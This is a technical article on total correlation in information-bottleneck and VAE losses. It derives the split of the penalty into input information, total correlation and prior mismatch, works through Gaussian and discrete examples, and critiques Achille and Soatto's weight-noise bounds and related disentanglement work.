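Total correlation enters the bottleneck penalty through an approximation. In *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) wanted to train neural networks on the bottleneck objective H(y|z) + βI(x;z). Neither term can be computed exactly for a large network, so they replaced each with an upper bound they could compute. They replaced H(y|z) with the average of −log q(y|z), where q is a second network that predicts the label from the code, and I(x;z) with the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)), where r is the prior. They wrote the code as z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε, where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and noise level and ε is a draw from a standard Gaussian. Because ε comes from outside the network, gradients pass through μ and σ in the usual way.

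On MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, a network with a 256-component code and a standard Gaussian prior misclassified 1.13% of test images, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without the penalty. Alemi and colleagues needed only the fact that the replacement for I(x;z) is an upper bound on it. Total correlation is part of the gap between that bound and I(x;z).

### Splitting the penalty

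Write R for the penalty before the weight β multiplies it. It is an average over inputs x and codes z drawn from the encoder:

R = E[log p(z|x) − log r(z)].

Add and subtract log p(z) inside the average:

R = E[log p(z|x)/p(z)] + E[log p(z)/r(z)] = I(x;z) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).

The first average is the definition of the input information. The second depends only on z, and codes drawn for randomly chosen inputs follow p(z), so it is the KL divergence from the code distribution to the prior. This step works for any prior. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it in this form in *Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* and note that R equals I(x;z) only if the prior equals the code distribution.

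Now suppose that the prior is factorised, r(z) = ∏ᵢ rᵢ(zᵢ). Add and subtract Σᵢ log p(zᵢ) in the second average:

KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) = E[log p(z)/∏ᵢ p(zᵢ)] + Σᵢ E[log p(zᵢ)/rᵢ(zᵢ)].

The first term on the right is TC(z). Each term of the sum involves a single component, so its average needs only that component's marginal, and it is the KL divergence from the marginal to its prior. The proof uses the factorised prior at this point only, to turn log r(z) into a sum with one term per component. Putting the two steps together gives

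R = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σᵢ KL(p(zᵢ) ‖ rᵢ(zᵢ)).

The last sum is the prior mismatch. None of the three parts can be negative, and therefore

TC(z) ≤ R − I(x;z) ≤ R.

The argument requires r to be a probability distribution and the quantities to be finite, but it assumes nothing about the task, the decoder or the shape of the encoder's noise. It therefore covers a two-component version of the MNIST network in which Alemi and colleagues let the noise in the two components be correlated. Most variational autoencoders meet the condition on the prior by default. *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents* (2026) still describes a standard Gaussian prior with independent components as the usual choice.

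The inequality cannot be improved without further assumptions, because some cases reach equality. Suppose the input is a fair bit, the code is n exact copies of it, and the prior is n independent fair coins. The encoder maps each input to a single code, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ under the prior, so R is n bits. The input information is 1 bit, and the total correlation is n − 1 bits. Each bit of the code has the same distribution as under the prior, so there is no mismatch term and TC(z) equals R − I(x;z).

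### A code that repeats itself

A Gaussian example shows all three parts. Let x be a standard Gaussian variable, and let the code be two noisy copies of it, z₁ = x + ε₁ and z₂ = x + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The prior is standard Gaussian in each component.

- Two equally noisy readings of x carry I(x;z) = ½ ln(1 + 2), or 0.549 nats.
- Each component has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so the correlation is 0.5 and TC(z) is the 0.144 nats found earlier for that correlation.
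- A Gaussian with variance 2 has a divergence of ½(2 − 1 − ln 2) from a standard Gaussian. Over two components the mismatch comes to 0.307 nats.

These add up to 1.000 nats, which matches the penalty computed directly. For a given x, each component is Gaussian with mean x and variance 1, so its divergence from the prior is x²/2. The two components together give x², which averages to 1.

A single component could carry the same information about x with a smaller penalty. Averaging z₁ and z₂ and multiplying by √(2/3) gives a component with variance 1. The average keeps everything the pair contains about x, so the new component still carries 0.549 nats. Its marginal matches the prior and it doesn't depend on another component, so its penalty is also 0.549 nats. A second component can remain in the code as pure noise without adding to the penalty. A decoder can estimate x with the same average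 squared error, 1/3, from either code, so minimising reconstruction error plus penalty favours the code without the repetition.

The table compares several codes for the same x, with values in nats and a standard Gaussian prior throughout.

| Code | Input information | Total correlation | Prior mismatch | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy copies, each with variance 2 | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0.307 | 1.000 |
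| The same copies, rescaled to variance 1 | 0.549 | 0.144 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Their rescaled average, plus a pure-noise component | 0.549 | 0 | 0 | 0.549 |
| Two copies with variance 1, of which 0.4 is noise | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.916 |

Rescaling the two copies removes the mismatch and lowers the penalty by 0.307 nats without changing the total correlation. The code with 40% noise has a lower penalty than the original pair but a higher total correlation. The penalty is an upper bound on total correlation, but reducing it during training does not necessarily reduce total correlation.

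### Learned priors and fixed priors

In *Information Dropout*, Achille and Soatto approached the same algebra from the other end. They wanted to add a total-correlation term γTC(z) to the bottleneck objective, which would normally require the incomputable p(z). Their Proposition 1 says that the difficulty disappears if γ = β. Minimising

task loss + β[I(x;z) + TC(z)]

over encoders is equivalent to minimising

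task loss + βR

over encoders and factorised priors together.

When the encoder is fixed, only one of the three parts of R, the mismatch, depends on the prior. Choosing rᵢ(zᵢ) = p(zᵢ) for every component makes the mismatch zero, so R equals I(x;z) + TC(z). Achille and Soatto prove this for discrete codes by setting derivatives to zero with a Lagrange multiplier, but the three-part formula gives the result directly and also covers codes with densities. For the two noisy copies above, the best factorised prior has variance 2 in each component and lowers the penalty from 1.000 to 0.693 nats.

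The result gives I(x;z) and TC(z) equal weight, and no choice of factorised prior makes R equal to I(x;z) + 2TC(z). Penalising total correlation more heavily than information therefore requires a separate estimate of total correlation.

The proposition also does not cover every prior the paper uses. For networks with ReLU activations (which set negative values to zero), Achille and Soatto choose a prior density proportional to 1/z for positive z. This density does not integrate to 1, so the "mismatch" can be negative and the inequality no longer holds. With their multiplicative noise, the penalty for an active component is −log α plus a constant, where α is the noise level, whatever the distribution of the underlying signal. If two components copy the same positive signal, their total correlation grows without limit as the signal's logarithm spreads more widely across the data, but the penalty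 does not change. The paper's log-normal prior for softplus activations is a proper distribution and does not have this problem.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, apply the decomposition to the variational autoencoder, with the prior fixed in advance. Their proof adds and subtracts the same two logarithms. They call the three parts "index-code mutual information", "total correlation" and "dimension-wise KL". The index is the number from 1 to N that they assign to each training example and treat as the input instead of the image. The input information, measured over the training set, therefore cannot exceed log N, the entropy of the index.

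With a fixed prior, the loss also penalises the mismatch between each component's marginal and the prior, which has nothing to do with dependence between components. Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, point out that someone who mainly wants independent components may prefer to relax the requirement that each one match the prior's shape. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, trained an ordinary VAE with 128 components on photographs of faces and found that about 20% of the components had a variance above 2. A marginal with variance v has a mismatch of at least ½(v − 1 − ln v) from a standard Gaussian, whatever its shape, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with that variance. Each of those components therefore adds at least 0.153 nats to the mismatch, and together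 they add nearly 4. When Gao and colleagues generated new faces by drawing each component from its own marginal instead of the standard Gaussian, they judged the images more realistic and more varied. The product of these marginals is also the best factorised prior in Proposition 1.

Each of the penalty's three parts can have its own weight. Chen and colleagues write the general loss with weights α, β and γ on information, total correlation and mismatch. Their β-TCVAE raises only β. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds an extra multiple of TC(z) to the ordinary VAE loss, which gives the same objective, though the two methods estimate total correlation differently. More recently, *Agentic Exploration of PDE Spaces using Latent Foundation Models for Parameterized Simulations* (2026) applies the separate weights to codes for simulated fluid flows.

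Chen and colleagues argue that the β-VAE separates factors because it penalises total correlation. The decomposition makes this a reasonable hypothesis but cannot establish it, because a β-VAE multiplies all three parts by the same number. The supporting evidence comes from experiments that vary the weights one at a time.

*A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (Lang, Rahman and Liu, 2026) combines a term β|R − C|, which holds the penalty R near a target of C nats, with a term γTC(z), which penalises dependence. The two terms overlap because R already contains TC(z), although the paper describes the first as mainly setting how much information passes and the second as setting how the code organises it. When R is below C, making the components more dependent can reduce the first term by raising R, and the second term has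 to counteract this. If R equals C, then TC(z) plus the mismatch between the marginals and their priors equals C − I(x;z). A code that carries the full C nats of information must then have independent components, with every marginal equal to its prior.

### Paying twice for the same information

Most encoders add independent noise to each component, so that p(z|x) = ∏ᵢ p(zᵢ|x). In that case total correlation has a second meaning. For a given input the components are independent, and the conditional entropies add up: H(z|x) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ|x). Subtract this from both parts of TC(z) = Σᵢ H(zᵢ) − H(z):

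TC(z) = Σᵢ [H(zᵢ) − H(zᵢ|x)] − [H(z) − H(z|x)] = Σᵢ I(x;zᵢ) − I(x;z).

Total correlation is then the sum of the information that each component carries about the input, minus the information that they carry together. In the example with two noisy copies, each component carries ½ ln 2, or 0.347 nats. The two add up to 0.693 nats, but the pair carries only 0.549 nats, so the total correlation is 0.144 nats.

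The same count works for the three XOR bits. If the input consists of the first two bits, each component carries 1 bit about it, for a sum of 3 bits, while the whole code carries 2. The extra bit is the third component's, which the first two determine jointly but neither determines alone.

Putting this formula into the decomposition simplifies the penalty:

R = Σᵢ [I(x;zᵢ) + KL(p(zᵢ) ‖ rᵢ(zᵢ))].

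The penalty counts all the information each component carries, even when another component carries the same information. This is how an ordinary bottleneck penalty discourages redundancy without comparing components with one another.

With correlated noise the formula needs one more term. Meo, Mahon and colleagues (2024), in *α-TCVAE*, give the general form,

TC(z) − TC(z|x) = Σᵢ I(x;zᵢ) − I(x;z),

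where TC(z|x) is the total correlation of the noise, averaged over inputs. The right-hand side can now be negative. Let x be a fair bit, let the encoder draw a second fair bit e at random, and let the code be z₁ = x XOR e and z₂ = e. The two components are independent, so TC(z) is zero. Each alone reveals nothing about x, but together they determine it. With a prior of two fair coins, the penalty is 1 bit, the least that any code carrying that bit can pay. So a code may have no redundancy, no total correlation and the lowest possible penalty, and still have no component that means anything by itself. Encoders with independent noise rule out this particular arrangement.

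Meo and colleagues set out to maximise the left-hand side, because they want each component to be informative. When the noise is independent, TC(z|x) is zero, so the quantity to maximise is the total correlation that other methods try to reduce. But they train on a lower bound. In its simplest case (α = 0), the bound is the negative of the VAE loss, apart from the constant H(x). With that constant included, it equals the negative of the sum of the total correlation, the mismatch and an error term for the decoder. This is a valid lower bound on TC(z), but it is never positive. Increasing it tends to make the code more independent, as training a VAE does.

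Gao and colleagues also reach the VAE loss from total correlation, by a more informative route. Their starting point is total correlation explanation, a principle that two of them, Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan, had proposed in 2014. It applies total correlation to the input as well as the code, and maximises

TC(x) − TC(x|z) − TC(z).

The first two terms measure how much of the dependence among the parts of the input, such as the pixels of an image, disappears once the code is known. The third subtracts dependence within the code. Suppose an image has two pixels that always show the same fair bit, so TC(x) is 1 bit. A code that records the bit once accounts for all of this dependence and has none within itself, so it scores 1 bit, the maximum. A code that copies both pixels also accounts for all of it, but the two copies have 1 bit of dependence between them, so the score is zero.

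For an encoder with independent noise, the redundancy formula (applied once to the input and once to the code) turns the objective into

Σᵢ I(xᵢ;z) − Σⱼ I(x;zⱼ).

The joint information I(x;z) appears in both halves and cancels. Gao and colleagues bound the first sum from below with a decoder that predicts each pixel separately. They bound the second from above with the penalty R, which exceeds that sum by exactly the mismatch. The result is the VAE loss with β = 1, up to sign and a constant.

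The two derivations treat information differently. The bottleneck objective penalises I(x;z) and trades that penalty against the task. Total correlation explanation gives no separate weight to I(x;z), and a component that records one pixel unrelated to all the others gains as much in the first sum as it loses in the second. Raising the weight on independence also affects the objectives differently. Multiplying TC(z) by β in total correlation explanation gives a bound with (β − 1)TC(z) added to the VAE loss, which is Kim and Mnih's objective. A β-VAE multiplies the input information and the mismatch by β as well. Gao and colleagues make this point, and it means their principle supports a penalty on total correlation more directly than it supports a heavier bottleneck.

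### Lowering the penalty by losing information

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* describes the VAE penalty as pushing the code distribution to match the prior, and therefore to factorise. The penalty does push in that direction, but a network can also lower it by discarding information, without changing total correlation.

Suppose again that x is a standard Gaussian variable, and that the decoder treats its reconstruction errors as Gaussian with a fixed variance of 0.1. The loss for a reconstruction with average squared error D is D/0.2 + βR, apart from a constant, and the smallest penalty that achieves this error is R = ½ ln(1/D). Setting the derivative to zero gives D = 0.1β. The best code carries 1.151 nats at β = 1, 0.458 nats at β = 4, and nothing from β = 10 onwards. One component is enough in every case, so the total correlation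 is always zero and the penalty falls only because the code carries less information.

A more flexible decoder can make the loss of information total as soon as β passes 1. The average reconstruction loss is never below H(x|z), which equals H(x) − I(x;z). Adding β times the three parts of R gives

VAE loss ≥ H(x) + (β − 1)I(x;z) + β[TC(z) + mismatch].

If the decoder is flexible enough to reach this floor with any code, including an empty one, the best code for β > 1 carries no information. At β = 1 the floor does not depend on I(x;z), so an informative independent code and pure noise give the same loss. This is one possible explanation for why VAEs with powerful decoders sometimes do not use their codes. Esmaeili and colleagues mention this failure for decoders that predict pixels one at a time.

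Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, prove a result of this kind for linear encoders and decoders with Gaussian noise. They derive the conditions that any stationary point of the loss must satisfy and apply them repeatedly as an update rule. For β > 1, each update introduces another factor of 1/β, and the encoder's weights shrink to zero. In simulations with 100 observed variables, 10 code components and 5 factors, this rule and ordinary gradient-based training collapsed in the same way. Their decoder learns its full noise covariance, so it can reproduce the distribution of Gaussian data without using the code. When the decoder's noise is fixed, as in the example with variance 0.1 above, the information in the code falls gradually as β increases. The abrupt collapse at β = 1 is therefore specific to their setting, but the pressure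 to reduce information is general.

### Penalties too large to constrain the code

At the other extreme, a code may carry plenty of information under a penalty too large to give a useful bound on dependence. Alemi and colleagues got their best MNIST results with β between 0.001 and 0.01, where the penalty R was on the order of 10 to 100 bits. Distinguishing ten digits takes only about 3.3 bits. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so the input information over the training set is at most log₂ 60,000, or 15.9 bits. At a penalty of 100 bits, between 84 and 97 bits must therefore be total correlation and mismatch, but the split between them can't be determined from the penalty alone. The excess could come from independent components with the wrong variances, or from a code that repeats the same few facts dozens of times.

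If the noise is independent across components, the bound tightens to TC(z) ≤ (1 − 1/n)R for n components. This follows from the redundancy formula, because the whole code carries at least as much information as its average component. Total correlation can make up at most half of the penalty when there are two components, but the correction is negligible for the 256 components of the MNIST network.

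### Priors with dependent components

If the prior has dependent components, log r(z) no longer splits into a sum, and the second step of the proof fails. An extra term appears:

KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)) = TC(z) + mismatch − E[log r(z)/∏ᵢ r(zᵢ)],

where the average is over the code distribution and r(zᵢ) is the prior's marginal. The last term gives the code credit for dependence of the kind that the prior expects. Esmaeili and colleagues describe the effect as matching the code's total correlation to the prior's. In the example with two noisy copies, a Gaussian prior with variance 2 and correlation 0.5 fits the code exactly. The penalty drops to 0.549 nats, all of it input information, and the total correlation of 0.144 nats costs nothing. An independent code with the same marginals would now pay 0.190 nats for failing to be correlated. A fully flexible prior, trained along with the encoder, can remove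 every charge for dependence.

A partial guarantee survives if the prior factorises over groups of components. With two groups A and B and a prior r(A)r(B),

R = I(x;z) + I(A;B) + KL(p(A) ‖ r(A)) + KL(p(B) ‖ r(B)).

The penalty still bounds the dependence between groups, but within each group it does not penalise dependence that is already in the prior. This suits a factor of variation that needs several components. Esmaeili and colleagues weight dependence between groups and within groups separately, partly to separate discrete factors from continuous ones. They say methods with a plain Gaussian prior do not do this reliably.

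Priors that depend on a class label c give a different partial guarantee. Zhang and colleagues show that the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z|c)) equals I(x;z|c) plus the average divergence from p(z|c) to r(z|c). If r(z|c) is factorised for each class, the same proof bounds the total correlation within classes, but not the dependence that the classes themselves create. For example, if there are two equally common classes, each of n components reveals the class, and the components are otherwise independent, then the total correlation is zero within each class but (n − 1) ln 2 nats over the whole data set. Zhang and colleagues also keep an ordinary penalty with an unconditional prior, which still bounds the overall total correlation if that prior is factorised.

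### Codes without noise

For a Gaussian encoder, one component with mean μ and noise variance σ² has a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) for a given input. As the noise vanishes, −ln σ² goes to infinity and takes the penalty with it. Dividing σ by ten adds about 2.3 nats per component, or roughly 590 nats for a code with 256 components. The −log α in Information Dropout diverges in the same way. None of this requires any dependence, since a code with a single component has zero total correlation at every noise level. The input information is going to infinity, and it takes the bound on TC(z) with it. (Discrete codes escape the problem, as the copied bits did.)

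Alemi and colleagues observed that training drove the encoder's noise towards zero as β approached zero, so the bound becomes less informative as its weight, β, shrinks. The bound also applies to the sampled code, whereas many users switch the noise off after training and keep only the mean code. In the example of two noisy copies of x, the mean code is the pair (x, x), whose total correlation is infinite. Ordinary classifiers have no noise in their activations, so Achille and Soatto put the noise in the weights instead.

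## The bound from noise in the weights

An ordinary classifier computes the same activations whenever it receives the same input. In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (journal version 2018), Achille and Soatto treat the weights of such a network as uncertain, which makes every activation noisy and the information in the activations finite. In the abstract, they claim that the information in the weights bounds the invariance and independence of the code from above and below, so that training implicitly improves both. The theorem they prove is narrower than this claim, since it shows that the noise in the weights approximately determines the sum I(x;z) + TC(z) only for a single linear layer and under several conditions.

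### Measuring information in the weights

The information in the weights is the mutual information between the trained weights w and the training set D:

I(w;D) = E_D[KL(q(w|D) ‖ q(w))].

Here q(w|D) is the distribution of weights after training on D, and q(w) is its average over all possible data sets. This is the formula for input information, with the training set in place of the input and the weights in place of the code. Finding q(w) is again impractical because it would require training on every possible data set, so Achille and Soatto again substitute a factorised prior. By the same algebra as for the bottleneck penalty, the resulting penalty exceeds I(w;D) by the total correlation of the weights plus a mismatch term.

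Achille and Soatto limit the information in the weights to reduce overfitting. They split the classification loss into an error that no model can avoid, two terms for what the network has failed to learn or use, and a negative term for the information that the weights hold about the training labels beyond what the process behind the data explains. Because this last term is negative, a network can lower its loss by memorising. Memorising takes an amount of information that grows with the number of examples, whereas learning the process takes at most a fixed amount, so they add β times the information in the weights to the loss. PAC-Bayes bounds lead to the same objective. They bound the average test error by the training error plus a multiple of KL(q(w|D) ‖ prior) divided by the number of examples. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) notes that the average of that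 divergence equals I(w;D) when the prior is q(w).

To get a formula, Achille and Soatto multiply each weight by random noise, w = εŵ, where ŵ is the value that training has learned and ln ε is Gaussian with mean −α/2 and variance α. The factor ε then has mean 1 and variance e^α − 1. Their prior is log-uniform, with density proportional to 1/|w|, so it treats every order of magnitude alike. On a logarithmic scale the weight is Gaussian with variance α and the prior is flat, so the divergence is minus the entropy of a Gaussian, up to a constant:

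information per weight = −½ ln α + C.

The constant C is infinite because, like the 1/z prior for ReLU activations, this prior is not a proper distribution. Achille and Soatto set it to zero, which does not affect gradients but makes the "information" negative when α is above 1. Neklyudov, Molchanov and colleagues (2017), in *Structured Bayesian Pruning via Log-Normal Multiplicative Noise*, studied the same pairing of noise and prior, applied to activations. They found that the only global optimum of their training objective had infinite noise, so that the model learned nothing from the data. Their remedy is to cut the prior off at both ends. If it covers the positive range of single-precision numbers, a weight with α = 0.1 holds about 4.9 nats instead of the 1.15 nats that C = 0 gives. Only differences in this quantity mean much: going from α = 1 to α = 0.1 adds 1.15 nats under either convention.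 (A real weight can't hold unlimited information in any case, since, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, its numerical precision sets a cap.)

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) raises a further objection, that Bayes' rule generally gives no proper posterior distribution over weights under a log-uniform prior. This matters less here, because Achille and Soatto define q(w|D) directly instead of deriving it from the prior. The one-layer result below concerns the noise level α and does not use the prior, which is needed only to translate α into information.

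### From noisy weights to a noisy code

Take a single layer z = Wx, give every weight the same α, and draw fresh noise for each input. Each component zᵢ uses its own row of weights, so for a given input the components are independent. The redundancy formula for encoders with independent noise then gives

I(x;z) + TC(z) = Σᵢ I(x;zᵢ),

and it is enough to work out what one component carries about the input.

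For a given x, component i has mean Σⱼ Ŵᵢⱼxⱼ and variance

vᵢ(x) = (e^α − 1) Σⱼ Ŵᵢⱼ²xⱼ².

Write Vᵢ for the variance of the component across the whole data set, which is the variance of this mean plus the average of vᵢ(x). Achille and Soatto assume that both distributions are approximately Gaussian, since each component is a sum of many terms. Subtracting one Gaussian entropy from the other then gives

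I(x;z) + TC(z) = ½ Σᵢ E[ln(Vᵢ/vᵢ(x))].

This is their Proposition 5.1. More noise increases vᵢ(x) by a larger factor than Vᵢ, so the sum falls as α grows.

Proposition 5.2 removes the dependence on the particular weights. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero. The variance of the mean is then Σⱼ Ŵᵢⱼ²E[xⱼ²], and the average noise variance is e^α − 1 times the same sum. Large weights amplify the signal and the noise equally, so the weights cancel, and the ratio of total variance to average noise variance is e^α/(e^α − 1) = 1/(1 − e^(−α)). If vᵢ(x) is also nearly the same for every input, each component carries

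g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)) nats.

The proposition bounds the sum per component, [I(x;z) + TC(z)]/dim(z), between g(α) and g(α) + c, where c is at most 1 and shrinks in proportion to 1/dim(x).

| α | Noise relative to the weight | Information per weight, with C = 0 (nats) | g(α) (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 32% | 1.15 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 131% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 253% | −0.35 | 0.07 |

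When the noise is small, g(α) almost equals the information per weight. If each weight in a layer holds 2.3 nats of information about the training set, then each component of the layer carries roughly 2.3 nats about a new input.

### Errors and missing conditions

The function g decreases in α, although Achille and Soatto call it strictly increasing. The sum I(x;z) + TC(z) increases as the weights hold more information. Their appendix omits the minus sign in g, which may explain the wording. *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017) repeats that wording. Achille and Soatto's formula relating noise to information also lacks a factor of 2 in the exponent. They print α = exp(−I/dim(W)), but −½ ln α per weight implies α = exp(−2I/dim(W)). At 1.15 nats per weight, the printed formula gives g = 0.65 instead of 1.18. Neither error changes the direction of the result.

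The proof has a larger gap for the lower bound, which it does not derive and which can fail if the inputs do not have mean zero. Suppose that x is the same for every example. Its entries are trivially uncorrelated and the code is pure noise, so I(x;z) and TC(z) are both zero, yet g(α) is positive. With centred inputs the lower bound holds, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. But the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so their means are positive unless the outputs are always zero, and the lower bound is not guaranteed for the next layer.

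The proof of the upper bound assumes that both the inputs and their squares are uncorrelated. If images vary in contrast, pixel values can be uncorrelated while their squares rise and fall together. Each component then carries some information about the contrast in addition to g(α), and this extra information does not shrink as the number of pixels grows. In real images, the pixel values themselves are usually correlated too. If 100 inputs with equal weights move together, their signals add up while the independent noise in the weights partly cancels. This makes the ratio of signal variance to noise variance 100 times higher, so at α = 0.1 each component carries about 3.4 nats instead of 1.18.

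### High total correlation in wide layers

Even where the proposition holds exactly, it fixes only the sum of input information and total correlation, and in a wide layer most of that sum can be total correlation. With 256 components, α = 0.1 and centred, uncorrelated inputs, the sum is about 301 nats. Over the MNIST training set, the input information is at most 11 nats (the 15.9 bits given earlier), so the total correlation must be at least 290 nats, because the components are 256 noisy readings of the same 11 nats. The total correlation could reach zero only if the sum fell to 11 nats, which requires α to be about 2.5, with noise more than three times as large as the weights themselves. Over the whole population of possible inputs, the components may carry more than 11 nats of input information, so the total correlation could be lower, but the proposition does not determine how the sum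 divides.

For deeper networks, Achille and Soatto prove a bound on I(x;z) alone. Information about the input cannot increase from one layer to the next, so the noisiest or narrowest layer limits how much can reach the layers after it. The bound is the smallest value of dim × [g(α) + 1] over the layers, where dim should be the layer's number of outputs, although the paper prints the number of inputs. This argument does not work for total correlation because a later layer can increase it, for example by copying one component many times.

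Press, Galanti and colleagues (2020), in *Emerging Disentanglement in Auto-Encoder Based Unsupervised Image Content Transfer*, tried to recover a bound on total correlation for an autoencoder that adds glasses, beards or smiles to photographs of faces. They treat g correctly as decreasing and move the input information to the other side:

TC(z) ≤ dim(z) g(α) − I(x;x̂) + a small remainder,

where x̂ is the reconstruction. An autoencoder that reconstructs well makes I(x;x̂) large, so the more it preserves, the less room remains for dependence. Press and colleagues call the assumption of uncorrelated layers "very restrictive" and say that they avoid it, but their formal lemma still assumes it for the inputs to the layer in question. They conclude that the coordinates of the code are almost independent. Their code has 2,048 numbers, so at α = 0.1 the first term is about 2,400 nats, and near-independence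 would follow only if the reconstruction preserved nearly that much. Their experiments tested the quality of the edited images, not the dependence between components.

### Minimal codes and nuisances

The argument for invariance uses only the input information. A nuisance n is anything that affects the input but is independent of the label y, such as the lighting in a photograph when the task is to name the object. Suppose that z is sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information that x has about y. Achille and Soatto prove that

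I(z;n) ≤ I(z;x) − I(x;y).

Since y and n influence the code only through x, the code has at most I(z;x) of information about the two together. By the chain rule, this joint information equals I(z;n) + I(z;y|n). Because y and n are independent, the second term is at least I(z;y), which equals I(x;y) because the code is sufficient. For ten equally common digits that are always legible, I(x;y) is 2.30 nats, so a sufficient code with 5 nats of information about the image can contain at most 2.70 nats about any nuisance.

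The inequality is nearly tight. For any discrete label y, one can construct a nuisance that contains everything about the input x that y leaves out. For this nuisance, the two sides differ by at most H(y|x), which is zero if the input determines the label. Therefore, among sufficient codes, the one with the least information about the input is also the least sensitive to nuisances. Its components may still be dependent, because the proof does not involve total correlation.

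### Random labels and cluttered digits

Achille and Soatto first tested whether their quantity measures memorisation. They trained a small version of the AlexNet image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. Memorising a random label lowers the loss by ln 10, or 2.30 nats, and should raise the information in the weights by the same amount. Memorising therefore reduces the penalised loss only if β is below 1. For training sets of various sizes, the network fitted the random labels only when β was below about 1. For three architectures trained on 10,000 random labels, the threshold was slightly below 1.

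In a second experiment, they fixed β at 0.1 and corrupted a growing share of 30,000 labels. Fitting completely random labels took about 3 nats more per example than fitting the true ones. This is the same order of magnitude as 2.30, and some excess is unsurprising because the measured quantity is an upper bound on I(w;D). With real labels, the network fitted the data without much overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. As β varied, test error on CIFAR-10 followed the textbook U-shaped curve and was high when the weights held very little or very much information, whereas adding more weights to the network only made the error level off.

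The test of invariance used MNIST digits with ten small squares, the nuisance n, placed at random over each image. Achille and Soatto trained a classifier at each of several values of β, then trained a second network to classify whether a code z and a pattern of squares came from the same image. They estimated I(z;n) from the second network's output. The estimate fell as β rose, while the information about the digit stayed constant. This trend agrees with the theory, although the method does not guarantee an accurate estimate and the noise was Gaussian instead of log-normal.

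None of these experiments measured total correlation, although Achille and Soatto had measured it in a classifier with noisy activations in their 2016 paper. The experiments therefore support the claims about memorisation and invariance but do not test the claim about independent components.

### Flat minima and stochastic gradient descent

Most networks are trained with neither weight noise nor an information penalty, so the theory has to explain why ordinary training would limit the information in the weights. Achille and Soatto look for an explanation in flat minima, where the loss is low and changes little when the weights move. Near a minimum, noise in weight i raises the loss in proportion to αᵢwᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction, and lowers the penalty by (β/2) ln αᵢ. The sum of the loss and the penalty is smallest when αᵢ is proportional to β/(wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ).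 If the curvature is 100 times smaller, the best noise variance is 100 times larger and the weight holds 2.3 nats less information. Summing over the weights gives an upper bound on their information that grows with their size and with the total curvature.

Flatness implies low information, but low information doesn't require flatness. In a ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by ten and divide those of the next by ten without changing any output. This changes the curvatures a hundredfold but leaves each wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ the same, so a minimum can look sharp and still have low information. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) cites this kind of argument, due to Dinh and colleagues, along with studies that found little correlation between sharpness and performance on new data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp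 Minima*, found that regularisers such as weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better test performance. By contrast, *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new measure of sharpness and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. The disagreement is partly about which measure to use, and *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses the PAC-Bayes bound to argue that sharpness needs to be paired with a separate measure of complexity.

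The remaining step is to show that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training method, tends towards solutions with low information. SGD estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which adds noise. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, prove that, in a continuous-time approximation and under assumptions about its long-run behaviour, SGD minimises the average of a potential function minus a multiple of the entropy of the weights. The multiple is the learning rate divided by twice the batch size. High entropy means imprecise weights, so this resembles an information penalty, and Chaudhari and Soatto infer that SGD naturally produces invariant codes. However, they prove that the potential equals the training loss only if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction,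 and in their networks the noise was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the directions. The bottleneck built into SGD therefore applies to a somewhat different loss, and showing that it leads to independent components still requires the one-layer proposition and its conditions.

Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, rebuilt the theory for networks whose weights are fixed after training. They add hypothetical noise to the weights, as much as they can without raising the loss too far, and define the "effective information" in the activations as the information that remains. It falls as the Fisher information of the weights falls, which measures how strongly the outputs react to small changes in the weights. In a ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10, smaller batches gave lower Fisher information, as the theory predicts. The new theorems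 cover invariance but not total correlation. They also leave a large gap between the computable quantity and the one that matters for generalisation. In a toy problem with one parameter, a bound based on Fisher information gave between 4,000 and 5,000 nats, while the mutual information between the parameter and the data was about 4 nats. Both fell as the batch size decreased, so Achille and colleagues argue that training can reduce the mutual information by reducing the Fisher information.

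### Recent measures of weight information

Newer work mostly uses weight information to study generalisation and memorisation, and tries to avoid arbitrary priors. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) connect weight information to codes in a different way. When an encoder encodes the same inputs it learned from, the information in the codes is at most what a fixed encoder would pass on plus what the encoder has absorbed from the inputs. The second part is at most the expected length of a message describing the weights. Like the corollary for deep networks, this result bounds the information in a code but does not address dependence between its components.

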